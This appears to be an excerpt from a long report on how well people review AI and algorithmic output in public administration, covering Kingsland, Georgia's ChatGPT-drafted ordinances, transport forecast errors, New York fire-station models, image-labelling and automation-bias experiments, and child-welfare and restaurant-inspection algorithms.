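The ordinance sorted data centers into four sizes and allowed those of 100,000 square feet or more only with a special permit and in "Light Industrial and Heavy Industrial" zoning districts. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* reports that Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district. The ordinance also required cooling systems that recirculate their water, but let the city manager approve an alternative if an engineer certified that it saved as much water. Kingsland normally gives such power to its planning commission or council.

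The missing district is the more embarrassing mistake but probably the less important one. Kingsland has light industrial land, so large data centers would have had one permitted zone instead of two. The waiver is closer to a material error, since it changes who decides how a data center may use water. It also reads like ordinary legal drafting, so to catch it a reviewer would have to know how Kingsland usually divides such powers, or ask.

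Spell was in the best position to catch both errors because he had the draft, the DeKalb text and access to the city's own code. Comparing the draft with DeKalb's version wouldn't necessarily have helped, because an accurately copied rule can still be wrong for the city that copies it. But anyone who looked up the list of districts in Kingsland's zoning code could have found the first error in minutes. The council members had a finished ordinance that looked competent, and nobody had told them that ChatGPT wrote it, according to the AI Governance Institute's summary of the investigation, *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). They may have assumed that whoever drafted the text had already checked it against the code.

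DeKalb was much more cautious with the same material. A DeKalb County file (2026) records that in August 2025 two of the county's five community councils recommended denying the proposal and three recommended deferring it. In October one recommended approval and four recommended deferral. The planning commission deferred the proposal in September and backed it in November. County staff worked on the text with the water department, the electricity company, developers and the public. WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026) reports that the county commission unanimously rejected the proposal in June 2026, after about a year of discussion. Kingsland had taken the closed-loop rule and the noise limits from a draft that DeKalb was still debating.

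### Why Kingsland withdrew it

The council rescinded the ordinance because the city had not held a public hearing, not because of ChatGPT's drafting errors. Georgia law requires a hearing before a zoning decision, and in April Emily Floore, who runs the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper, told Spell that there hadn't been one. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law", according to Raw Story's *Reword this without sound like we broke the law* (2026). Spell maintains that the city may not have needed a hearing, since the ordinance didn't explicitly amend the zoning code.

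People also make this mistake without AI. GPB (2025) reported that Jones County, also in Georgia, rescinded its own data center rules in November 2025 because officials had not advertised the change early enough. State law requires a newspaper notice 15 to 45 days before the hearing. So the missing hearing is not evidence that ChatGPT misled anyone. It still matters for oversight, because a hearing is one of the few points at which people outside city hall read the text.

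By early May, Kingsland's staff had reviewed the ordinance again. In a public notice, the city said the ordinance needed more work, including on how it fitted the zoning regulations, and the city manager apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight", according to News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). ChatGPT drafted the apology too, and Spell asked it whether the text looked AI-created. The notice proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days, but on 11 May the council voted 4–0 to rescind it and barred data center applications for 365 days.

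By then the city had come close to applying the ordinance to its first real case. Eleven days after the March vote, a businessman, Kirk Tovey, had asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. He withdrew the request on 4 May, after what The Current (2026) calls an unusual plea from the commander of the nearby naval submarine base. If the hearing had taken place and Tovey had gone ahead, the city would have applied the rules, with their missing district and their waiver, to that site.

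In Statesboro, another Georgia city, a draft changed considerably during a longer process. The planning commission unanimously recommended rules that allowed "hyperscale" data centers on sites of up to 200 acres. Council members and the city's environmental commission then proposed changes, and the final version bans hyperscale centers, caps sites at 50 acres and calls for better sound studies, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Statesboro council approves data centers ordinance after hearing opposed citizens*. The council also held a second public hearing that its rules didn't require. Several groups evidently read the text closely enough to want it changed, but they mostly changed policy rather than corrected mistakes, so this doesn't prove that Statesboro would have noticed a nonexistent zoning district.

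### The water fees and the forty-second reply

Kingsland's water ordinance came from the same manager in the same way, and although it isn't a planning rule, in this case a specialist did review the text. In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT, in one sentence, for an ordinance on backflow, which is when used water flows back into the public supply. ChatGPT produced a version and offered a "fully formatted ordinance", and Spell replied "yes" 40 seconds later. He also said yes to a resolution setting fees and a guide for implementing the rules. The session took three minutes, according to *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT* in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, and the council approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later.

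At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read 160 words in 40 seconds. That isn't enough to review an ordinance, but Spell was only accepting an offer of a longer draft, and he still had two weeks to read it before the vote. The fast replies are better evidence of who chose the contents than of whether he reviewed them. The package included the fees, the inspection deadlines and the guide because ChatGPT suggested them and Spell agreed.

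Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, said he had read the ordinance before it went to the council. He didn't recognise a $50 inspection fee when Hsieh asked him about it. He said the $25 annual registration fee for each device was a mistake, because owners were supposed to pay it only once. Over ten years, the owner of one device would pay $250 instead of $25.

Gaddy may have overlooked the error, or he may never have seen it. He said only that he had read the ordinance, and ChatGPT put the fees in a separate resolution, which perhaps nobody showed him. The remedy depends on which happened. If he saw the word "annual" and didn't notice the mistake, he needed a reason to check each number, but if he never saw the resolution, the city had sent its best reviewer the wrong document. He knew the right answer in either case, since he gave it as soon as a reporter asked about that specific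 fee. A question as narrow as "does the owner pay this once or every year?" would probably have been enough to catch the error.

After Hsieh showed Spell evidence that whole ordinances had come from ChatGPT, Spell answered that "every single ordinance does get human review". This may be true, since Gaddy's reading was a human review and so, in a sense, was the council's vote. According to the AI Governance Institute, Spell added that if ChatGPT's output meets his needs without editing, the city will use it as written. That is reasonable if somebody has read the draft carefully, but Kingsland had no AI policy requiring anyone to record which parts they had checked.

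The council adopted a policy on discrimination even faster, voting 4–0 four days after ChatGPT wrote it from a single prompt, with only the contact details changed.

Reviewers can look up an annual fee to see whether it is wrong, but they couldn't check some of ChatGPT's contributions that way. An ordinance on small homes required them to be at least 152 metres (500 feet) from existing single-family subdivisions, and Spell couldn't remember whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the distance. When someone asked him for the reasoning behind part of a resolution that suspended apartment building, he replied that they would have to ask GPT, El País reports. A planning rule needs a reason, and a reviewer can't test the reason if the person who submitted the rule doesn't have one.

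### Errors that city staff caught

Records from Washington State are more encouraging. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (KNKX, 2025) reports that the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages, mostly from Bellingham and Everett. The logs contained many errors that ChatGPT had introduced into drafts of official documents. Staff had corrected most of them, according to the account published by Range Media.

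One of these cases concerns planning directly. Everett's staff used ChatGPT while updating the city's comprehensive plan, which guides its growth to 2044. ChatGPT repeatedly got percentages about the city's residents wrong, but the mistakes did not reach the final draft (The Herald, *Keep a mindful eye on government use of AI chatbots*, 2025). The staff had asked a narrow question with a numerical answer they could check against data, whereas Spell had asked for an entire law.

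The reporters could only count errors that they recognised themselves, so "most were corrected" does not show that staff caught more than half of all errors. An invented figure that looked plausible to the staff might have looked plausible to a journalist too. The logs also come from staff who were chatting with the tool line by line, and they were probably more attentive than staff who receive a finished report.

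Invented references, the best-known kind of chatbot error, should be among the easier ones to catch, because anyone can search for a title without knowing the subject. The Herald recalls that a White House report on children's health cited studies that do not exist, as The Washington Post found in May 2025. Those references still reached publication, which suggests that nobody searched for them. A real study that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch, because it turns up in a search and the reviewer has to read it to find the error.

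### Fifty years of travel forecasts

Planners reviewed model output long before ChatGPT. To decide whether to build a railway or widen a road, they use a travel demand model, which estimates how many trips people will make, where they will go, whether they will drive or take transit, and which route they will choose. These estimates depend on assumptions about future population, jobs, fares and fuel prices. Consultants or agency staff run the model, managers read the results, and elected boards and funding agencies rely on them. After the project opens, the forecast can be compared with a count of actual passengers or vehicles.

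The first systematic counts showed that ridership forecasts were far too high. In *Urban Rail Transit Projects* (1989), Don Pickrell, an economist at the US Department of Transportation, compared forecasts with results for ten federally supported projects, nine of which had comparable ridership forecasts. Washington's metro came closest, with 28% fewer riders than forecast. The other eight fell short by 54% to 85%.

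Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2005) found much the same internationally in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, which covered 210 projects in 14 countries. On average, rail projects attracted 51% fewer passengers than forecast, and about nine in ten rail forecasts were too high. Roads carried about 10% more traffic than forecast on average, but the errors ran in both directions, and half the road forecasts were out by more than 20%.

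Forecasts were more accurate in a much larger American study of roads. Erhardt, Hoque and colleagues (2020), in *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research*, found that traffic was typically about 6% below forecast. The average error in either direction was about 17% across 1,291 projects, according to McCahill (2019), in *How reliable are traffic forecasts?*, a summary of the work. In the 1990s it was nearer 28%. Erhardt and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found larger errors, with a median of about 40% across 39 road projects in Virginia.

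Because a road has a whole number of lanes, a 17% forecasting error may not change what gets built. McCahill reports that 95% of the forecasts were accurate to within half a lane, so few of them would have led an agency to build a road of clearly the wrong size. The error is more serious when a rail line gets half its expected passengers, because an accurate forecast might have led the city to choose buses or build nothing.

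### Honest mistakes or sales figures?

Reviewers had years to examine the rail forecasts, and they still approved numbers that were twice too high. Many of them may not have wanted lower numbers. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed officials, consultants and planners for *Ethics and Advocacy in Forecasting for Public Policy* (1990). They told him repeatedly that they had had to revise forecasts because the results did not satisfy their superiors. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues take a similar view. They argue mainly that honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as forecasters learn, but the rail forecasts were nearly all too high and did not improve over the 30 years they studied.

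Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* that honest forecasters could produce the same pattern. Suppose five cities each propose a line that would carry 20,000 passengers a day, and their honest but imprecise forecasters predict 12,000, 16,000, 20,000, 24,000 and 28,000. The average forecast is right, but if the government funds the line with the highest forecast, that line will carry 29% fewer passengers than promised. Anyone who studies only completed projects will find a bias, even though the forecasters were unbiased.

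Selection surely explains some of the shortfall. It's harder to believe that it explains lines that fell 70% or 80% short of their forecasts, unless the forecasts were too imprecise to be used for ranking projects. The contrast with roads is consistent with both selection and deliberate overstatement, because agencies had less reason to inflate road forecasts and also less need to use them to choose between roads. Wachs's interviews are the most direct evidence of deliberate overstatement, though they don't show how common it was.

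The interviews matter more for oversight than the averages do. A manager who sends back every low forecast and accepts every high one makes the model's output worse, however carefully they review it. A council that badly needs a quick decision or a developer's money has a stake in what its software recommends, unlike the flight-simulator students, who had no stake in whether the automated aid was right.

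### Did federal review help?

The Federal Transit Administration, which pays for much of America's new rail, responded by checking how applicants produced their forecasts. Since the early 2000s it has also required the cities it funds to carry out before-and-after studies, in which they keep the forecast that won the grant, count passengers about two years after opening, and explain the difference. Forecasters therefore know that someone will eventually publish the comparison.

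The agency's own comparisons in 2003 and 2007 found smaller shortfalls than Pickrell had, although most projects still attracted fewer riders than forecast. It is uncertain how much of this improvement came from the reviews. Many of the later projects extended existing lines, where passengers could already be counted, which makes forecasting easier. Computers and survey data also improved. Road forecasts appear to have become more accurate after the 1990s without an equivalent federal programme, so rail forecasts would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

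The reviews probably still did some good, because they gave reviewers past results to compare new forecasts with. Pickrell's local boards saw a single number and a thick technical report. A federal reviewer who has read twenty earlier before-and-after studies knows how such forecasts usually turn out and can ask why a new one should be different. But this kind of checking is slow, because a forecast's accuracy is known only years after the decision.

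### New York's fire stations

A model can also calculate correctly but measure the wrong thing. In 1969 New York City and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, set up the New York City-RAND Institute. One of its teams modelled where to station fire companies, the crews that staff an engine or a ladder truck. Alarms had risen steeply and the city was short of money, and from 1972 it used this work to help decide which companies to close or move.

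The analysts judged fire protection mainly by how far, or for how long, a crew had to travel. Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum set out the basic relationship in *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances* (1973). In a slightly simplified form it is:

average distance = *k* × √(*A* / (*N* − *b*))

Here *A* is the area, *N* is the number of companies based there, *b* is the average number already out on calls, and *k* is a constant that depends on the street layout.

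In a hypothetical example, two fire districts are the same size. The busy one has nine companies, but four are usually out, so five are available. The quiet one has four companies, all usually available. Closing one company raises the average distance to a fire by 12% in the busy district, where four remain available, and by 15% in the quiet one, where three do. The busy district has many more fires, so a closure there makes far more people wait longer, even though it looks fair because both districts then have the same average distance. Someone who forgets to subtract the four companies that are out would calculate that the busy district's closure adds only 6%.

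Travel time was a reasonable measure, and the analysts knew it was a proxy for deaths and damage, which they couldn't reliably predict. But it didn't account for how fast a fire would spread through a run-down tenement, or what happened to a block after the third fire in a month. The journalist Joe Flood adds in *The Fires* (2010) that the team's field measurements led it to treat traffic as almost irrelevant, contrary to the experience of most New York drivers.

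Firefighters could have caught these omissions, and their unions fought the closures. But the unions were also defending jobs, which made their objections easy to discount. City hall needed to save money and could cite the model as a technical reason for cuts in neighbourhoods with little political influence.

The harm done by the fire company closures is still in dispute. Seven census tracts in the Bronx lost more than 97% of their buildings to fire and abandonment between 1970 and 1980, according to Flood. He blames the closures for much of the destruction, as do Deborah and Rodrick Wallace in *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998). Bench Ansfield's *Born in Flames* (2025) puts more weight on landlords who had their own buildings burned for the insurance money. In *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (2004), Kolesar, who had worked on the models, and Linda Green present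 the institute's fire research as a success. Defenders can also fairly argue that a city running out of money would have closed fire companies even without a model.

Both sides accept that the city closed fire companies in places that were burning, and that travel time was central to the analysis. They disagree about how many of the fires would have happened anyway, and about how far officials followed the model or used it to justify cuts they had already chosen. Fifty years later, nobody has resolved these questions, partly because the city never ran the most useful comparison, between similar neighbourhoods that did and did not lose a company.

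## Do people notice mistakes in maps and images that a model has drafted?

The errors in Kingsland's ordinances and in the rail forecasts were in words and numbers, but planning officers also check maps, drawings and photographs. None of the experiments below tested planning officers. The participants most like them were 24 undergraduates in an Israeli university department that covers urban planning. The rest were mostly school students, soldiers, cadets, mappers and members of the public. The experiments are therefore a better guide to which errors people tend to miss than to how many a planner would miss.

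### Disagreement without a model

People who interpret aerial images often disagree, so when a reviewer changes an AI's label, it isn't obvious which of them was right. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) followed about 74,000 labels through two rounds of checking. Working without AI suggestions, 187 people rated the damage to buildings in satellite, crewed-aircraft and drone images taken after hurricanes and other disasters. Nearly all were high-school students with about seven minutes' instruction. One reviewer then checked each image, and a committee reviewed the results and set the final labels.

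The committee changed 37% of the original satellite labels, and 21% after the single reviewer had checked them. For photographs from crewed aircraft, the figures were 25% and 14%. One reviewer therefore removed a little under half of the disagreement between the labels and the committee.

The reviewers and the committee differed mainly over labels that the reviewers had left unchanged. When a reviewer changed a satellite label, the committee kept the reviewer's version 77% of the time and restored the original only 10% of the time. But it also changed 20% of the labels that the reviewer had left alone, and these made up most of its corrections. The reviewers were checking teenagers' work, so automation bias can't explain why they left those labels unchanged. When people approve too much of an AI's output, part of the reason is probably an ordinary reluctance to change finished work, and a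 planning authority would have the same problem with a junior colleague's draft.

The committee could be wrong too, since nobody visited the buildings. Software had merged the ratings of buildings that straddled two images, always keeping the worst one, but that can't explain most of the committee's changes, because the committee raised more ratings than it lowered.

Sharper images seem to help a lot. After review, the committee changed only 7% of the labels from drone photographs, in which a pixel covers about 3 centimetres of ground, compared with 30 centimetres in the satellite images. The drone images came from a different mix of disasters and annotators, which may explain part of the gap. But *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) compared labels for the same buildings. The labels differed in 7.4% of 16,261 pairs of satellite views, and in at least 29% of pairs of one satellite and one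 drone view. A reviewer who checks a label against the satellite image it came from may find nothing wrong, even if a drone photograph would show a hole in the roof.

Disagreement can also be low. In *BD Open LULC Map* (2025), two groups who separately labelled land use in Dhaka, Bangladesh, differed on 3.93% of the pixels. Broad land uses are easier to tell apart than minor and major damage. Most pixels also lie well inside a field or a built-up block, where there is little to disagree about, so the groups could still have disagreed often along the edges.

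In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024) asked Israeli undergraduates to find and outline every small solar panel in aerial photographs of the Negev desert, then compared their work with a map that several experts had agreed on. The students missed real panels more often than they mistook other objects, such as boilers, for panels. Six of the students had worked on professional mapping projects, for 22 months on average, but they did no better than the others.

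Half of the students worked in chains of three, where the first drew the panels and the other two corrected the drawing in turn. The other half worked alone, and the researchers combined their maps by majority vote, three at a time. Neither arrangement found significantly more of the panels than the other, or than individuals did. The chains also drew less precise outlines, which included more of the surrounding ground. These results don't support the idea that a second and third person will reliably find what the first one missed, but with only four chains and six experienced students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from review or from experience.

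### Searching with a highlighted target

When software marks something on an image, it also changes where people look. In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) had 16 military personnel fly an unmanned aircraft and search the terrain for camouflaged targets. The display highlighted some of the targets. The highlighting was always right in one condition and right 75% of the time in another.

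Yeh's (2000) dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that highlighting helped people detect the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, an effect psychologists call attentional tunnelling. Someone searching without help has to scan the whole scene and may notice other things on the way. With a highlight, the searcher can go straight to the marked spot, identify what is there and stop, and so may never look at an unmarked object elsewhere.

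People noticed unexpected targets more often when the highlighting was only partly reliable, presumably because they had more reason to keep searching for themselves. "Reliable" here refers to whether the highlights people saw were correct, not whether the display highlighted everything. A mapping tool could likewise be right about every tree it marks and still leave out a tenth of the trees. If reviewers learn that its marks are always right, they may become less likely to find the trees it left out.

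Suppose a tool has circled 12 trees on an old tree preservation order that protects 13. A reviewer who checks each circle will confirm 12 correct trees and could easily sign off the record. To find the thirteenth, the reviewer has to read the original map as if there were no draft. This example is extrapolated from soldiers looking for camouflaged targets. They had less time than a council employee has with a scanned map, but the mechanism doesn't seem specific to soldiers.

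### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested what people do when advice contradicts their own reading of an image. About 9,000 adults in nine countries learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds with only part of the aircraft visible and seven or ten seconds to decide. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

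Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time, those who knew a moderate amount 25%, and those who knew most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the middle group switched most often because a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

But switching was sometimes the right choice, because half the advice was right. Participants also did little better than chance on the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when tossing a coin would average 2.5. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Participants who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time on AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

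A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), looked at wrong AI advice separately. It compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 8.3% of the rounds where it gave one, compared with 18.2% for the others. The cadets had done much better during practice (77% right against 52%), but adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference in switching. Their training may have helped, though the comparison can't establish that.

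Both percentages probably understate how often people gave up a right answer, because some participants' first answers already matched the AI's wrong advice, so they had no right answer to give up. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice far more often, in about 45% of rounds, but that figure looks too high. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include many rounds in which the participant's first answer already matched the AI's advice, and keeping that answer doesn't count as rejecting the advice.

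Even 18% is far below the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed in the flight simulator. The aircraft task involved no joystick, and participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, as Seattle's permit reviewers had. A council employee who opens a scanned map with the boundary already drawn on it hasn't committed to an answer first. The aircraft experiments also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice anything the AI failed to mention.

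### Correcting a model's draft

In several recent studies, people corrected a model's drawing, which is closer to what Extract's users do. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, gave 120 people street photographs in which a model had drawn boxes around objects. The researchers had carefully redrawn the boxes themselves as a standard for comparison.

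The model's boxes overlapped the correct ones by 86.9% on average, by the same measure that i.AI used for Extract. After people spent about 27 seconds reviewing each photograph, the overlap was 88.3%. That gain is about a tenth of what a perfect score would have required. A perfect score isn't quite possible, because two careful people won't draw identical boxes, but the improvement was still small for the time spent.

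The reviewers also often adjusted boxes that were already well placed, and they were less likely to adjust a box when the model's uncertainty about its edges was higher. Colouring the uncertain edges reversed this pattern.

There is less evidence about maps. *AI-assisted mapping*, from the Heidelberg geoinformatics institute HeiGIT, describes early work on measuring what people do when they check map data an AI has drafted. HeiGIT notes that people often treat human involvement as a guarantee of quality, although nobody clearly understands what the mappers contribute.

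OpenStreetMap, the map that volunteers build and edit, contains many buildings drawn by AI. According to Heidelberg University's *AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap*, people modify these buildings less often than others. The AI's outlines could be better, or they could be in places where nobody is looking. Three-quarters of them are in five countries, so the second explanation is quite plausible. The low rate of edits in the PlanAssist trial is ambiguous in the same way.

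*User testing of AI-assisted mapping tool fAIr* reports that the tool, which drafts building outlines, often combined separate buildings into a single outline, especially in dense areas or poor images. Somebody noticed these mistakes, but that doesn't show what share of the model's mistakes people catch.

Experience may make people more willing to correct such drafts. According to an account on OpenStreetMap's website, advanced mappers in a humanitarian mapping experiment were less tempted to accept poor machine predictions to save time. Experience made no clear difference in the solar panel experiment, but the students there were drawing from scratch or correcting each other, so they had no AI predictions to accept.

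### Following the satnav

Drivers also follow maps that contradict what they can see. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) collected 158 news reports, published since 2010, of serious incidents involving navigation devices, in which 52 people died. One driver ended up in a swamp and explained, "I don't know the area at all". The paper also describes a driver who set off for a nearby railway station in Belgium and arrived in Croatia, after passing road signs in several languages.

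In the reports that showed whether the driver was local, 78% of drivers were not. Locals seem likely to be better at spotting errors, though the figure doesn't prove it, because people use navigation more when they are away from home. A planning officer who has never visited a site is in a similar position to a driver in a strange town.

Lin and colleagues couldn't use the news reports to calculate how often people follow wrong directions, because they didn't know how many times a device had sent someone the wrong way, including the times the driver saw the water and stopped. The 158 incidents would be 1.6% of 10,000 such occasions but only 0.0016% of ten million, and the news coverage would be the same in either case. Reporters are also more likely to cover deaths than detours, and the search covered only stories in English. Some of the incidents don't involve misplaced trust at all, such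 as the one in which a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

The collection establishes that people sometimes follow a map despite obvious evidence that it is wrong, with serious consequences for themselves. This can happen repeatedly in the same place. In Herisau, Switzerland, cars and delivery trucks looking for a residential street keep getting stuck on a steep gravel track closed to vehicles, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*.

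### Which spatial errors are hard to see

A displaced boundary is easy to see if it cuts through a roof or runs down the wrong side of a road. It is much harder to see in open ground, where the shape looks right and there is nothing nearby to compare it with. An error of one metre is about seven pixels wide in an aerial photograph with 15-centimetre pixels, and about three in a satellite image. An Extract draft of a large conservation area could be tens of metres out and still count as good.

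People can find many displaced shapes if that is their whole task. For *CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (2024), a set of drone images of disaster areas, people laid Microsoft's building outlines over the images and corrected the position of 36% of them by hand. Software had drawn the outlines from satellite images. *Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters* (2024) explains that the displacement varied from place to place, so sliding the whole layer across could not fix it. A reviewer who finds that one corner of a map lines up can't assume that the rest does. After two hurricanes, misaligned map data reduced the performance of a damage-assessment model by at least 39.1%, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025).

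Missing features are probably harder to catch than displaced ones, as the solar panel and target-search experiments both suggest. One missing tree out of forty is hard to notice, though a gap in a regular terrace of houses is conspicuous. Two buildings merged into one outline are also hard to spot, because the outline covers roughly the right ground and only the count is wrong. An officer who uses the map to count the homes a scheme would overlook could be one short.

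A wrong attribute on a correct shape may be the easiest or hardest error to see, depending on whether the attribute is visible. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues argue that a cyclist labelled as a tram is easier to notice than a misplaced box, which sounds right, although they didn't measure it. Reviewers can miss even visible labelling errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a tendency to confirm whatever label the software proposes, and explains that most cases are clear, so people settle into a rhythm and lose focus. Reviewers sorted objects with less bias when they saw no proposed label, but they took much longer.

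Many planning attributes don't show in a photograph. A reviewer can't tell from above whether a building is listed or when a council confirmed a tree preservation order, and has to check another record. Attribute errors were common in the satnav incidents. Among the 120 with an identifiable technological cause, 64 involved a missing or incorrect attribute, such as a road's surface or a bridge's height, and only 5 involved a missing or incorrect feature, such as a road. This doesn't mean that attributes are wrong more often than roads are missing. A driver whose map lacks a road usually takes another one, and newspapers don't report that.

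None of these experiments measured how often people notice an outdated base map, the background layer beneath everything else. This may be the hardest error to catch from a desk. Suppose a neighbour added a rear extension last year and the base map still shows the old wall. An AI could measure the gap between the two houses correctly on the map and still be three metres out on the ground. An officer who checks the measurement on the same map will get the same answer, and will probably learn about the extension only from a recent photograph, a site visit or a letter from the neighbour.

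## Do public officials follow wrong advice from an algorithm?

Officials sometimes follow wrong advice from an algorithm, and some also ignore correct advice. Researchers have studied this with child-welfare call workers, restaurant inspectors, police officers and other civil servants, who, like planning officers, make decisions about others on behalf of a public authority. None of the studies tested planning officers, and the algorithms mostly produced a score or a ranking, which is much simpler to review than a drafted report.

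### A fault in the child-welfare scores

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave its call workers a tool that shows a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. It calculates the score from administrative records, such as the family's earlier contact with child welfare and the courts. One model estimates how likely each child is to enter care outside the home, and another estimates how likely someone is to report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that any child in the case gets from either model. If the score for care outside the home is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation mandatory, although the worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

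Some of these scores were wrong because some of the software's database queries wrongly returned zero when it looked up a family's history. The county later discovered and disclosed the fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, then recalculated the scores and compared the score each worker had seen with the correct one. Setting this up as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant showing workers false scores for real children.

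Most of the scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to test whether workers simply followed the tool. If they had, families with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whether or not the score was correct.

Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score should have been higher, and around 30% otherwise. They seem to have been right about these families. Social workers who visited them opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same band. Among families that should have had the mandatory label, workers sent about the same proportion for investigation whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

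Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high, and they treated these cases noticeably differently only in the top band. They went ahead with an investigation in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and in 57% of the cases given that label by mistake. So they overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and less than 34% of the correct ones. This gives a d′, a measure of sensitivity, of at least about 0.24, which is better than chance but far below the 2.05 of the careful planning office in the earlier example. The figure is only a rough guide, because a family that should have scored 16 instead of 18 may still have needed a visit.

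The difference between the two kinds of error probably arose because workers could more easily spot a score that was too low. The fault turned real events into zeros, so a worker who opened the family's record might see three earlier reports that weren't counted in the score, which was a definite reason to disagree with it. There was no such obvious clue when a score was too high. Workers may also have been more afraid of missing an abused child than of making an unnecessary visit.

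Someone who never looked at the score would also pass this test, but the workers did use it. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for. But among cases that qualified for the mandatory label, or would have before the tool existed, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the workers neither ignored the tool nor followed it blindly, which seems right.

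The size of the effect is less certain. Some recalculated scores differed because the facts of the case had changed, for instance when a different adult turned out to be the alleged perpetrator. Those scores may reflect information that nobody had when the call came in, which would make the workers look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

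They also mention an older study from Maryland, where judges received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The call workers, by contrast, were better at correcting scores that were too low. Both groups caught errors in one direction more often than in the other, a difference that a single catch rate would have hidden.

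### Inspectors who ignored good advice

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes a large American city's trial of two algorithms that predicted where restaurant inspectors would find the most violations. When the trial began in early 2016, inspectors were supposed to visit every establishment in their area at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them.

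The simpler algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other, a machine-learning model, also used data from the review site Yelp, such as ratings, prices and opening hours. Each inspector first ranked the restaurants they planned to visit. The city added the top choices of both algorithms, shuffled the list and asked the inspectors to visit the restaurants in the new order. The city scored a minor violation as 1 point, a critical one as 2, and one that could cause food-borne illness as 5.

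| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average violation points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Algorithm with Yelp data only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

The places the algorithms chose averaged about 5 more points, equivalent to one more violation of the most serious kind, but inspectors were only half as likely to visit them. This is under-reliance, because the inspectors rejected advice that was better than their own judgement.

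The inspectors made about 227 visits to the restaurants in the table and found violations worth around 1,830 points. By a rough calculation, they would have found about 2,560 points, or 40% more, if they had visited all 205 restaurants that only an algorithm had picked and used the other 22 visits for their own choices.

The 40% estimate assumes that the restaurants inspectors skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited from the same list, which nobody knows. Past violations may also partly reflect which restaurants happened to get a strict inspector. The estimate could well be too high, but the loss would disappear only if the inspectors had been very good at skipping the clean restaurants.

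Inspectors who departed from the list most often explained that it did not account for distance, and the city did want them to avoid long journeys. But an algorithm's choice was often closer to them than the restaurant they went to next. Glaeser and colleagues also found that the inspectors' own choices were not significantly more overdue for a visit, more popular or more likely to have serious violations. Inspectors seem to have trusted rules of thumb instead. For example, they favoured older businesses, with an average age of about seven years compared with two or three for the algorithms' choices.

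The city told the inspectors that its data team had used data to find extra restaurants likely to have violations, but didn't mention that an algorithm had chosen them. The inspectors were reportedly enthusiastic about the idea, so a dislike of algorithms probably doesn't explain their behavior. They may have preferred their own list to anyone else's.

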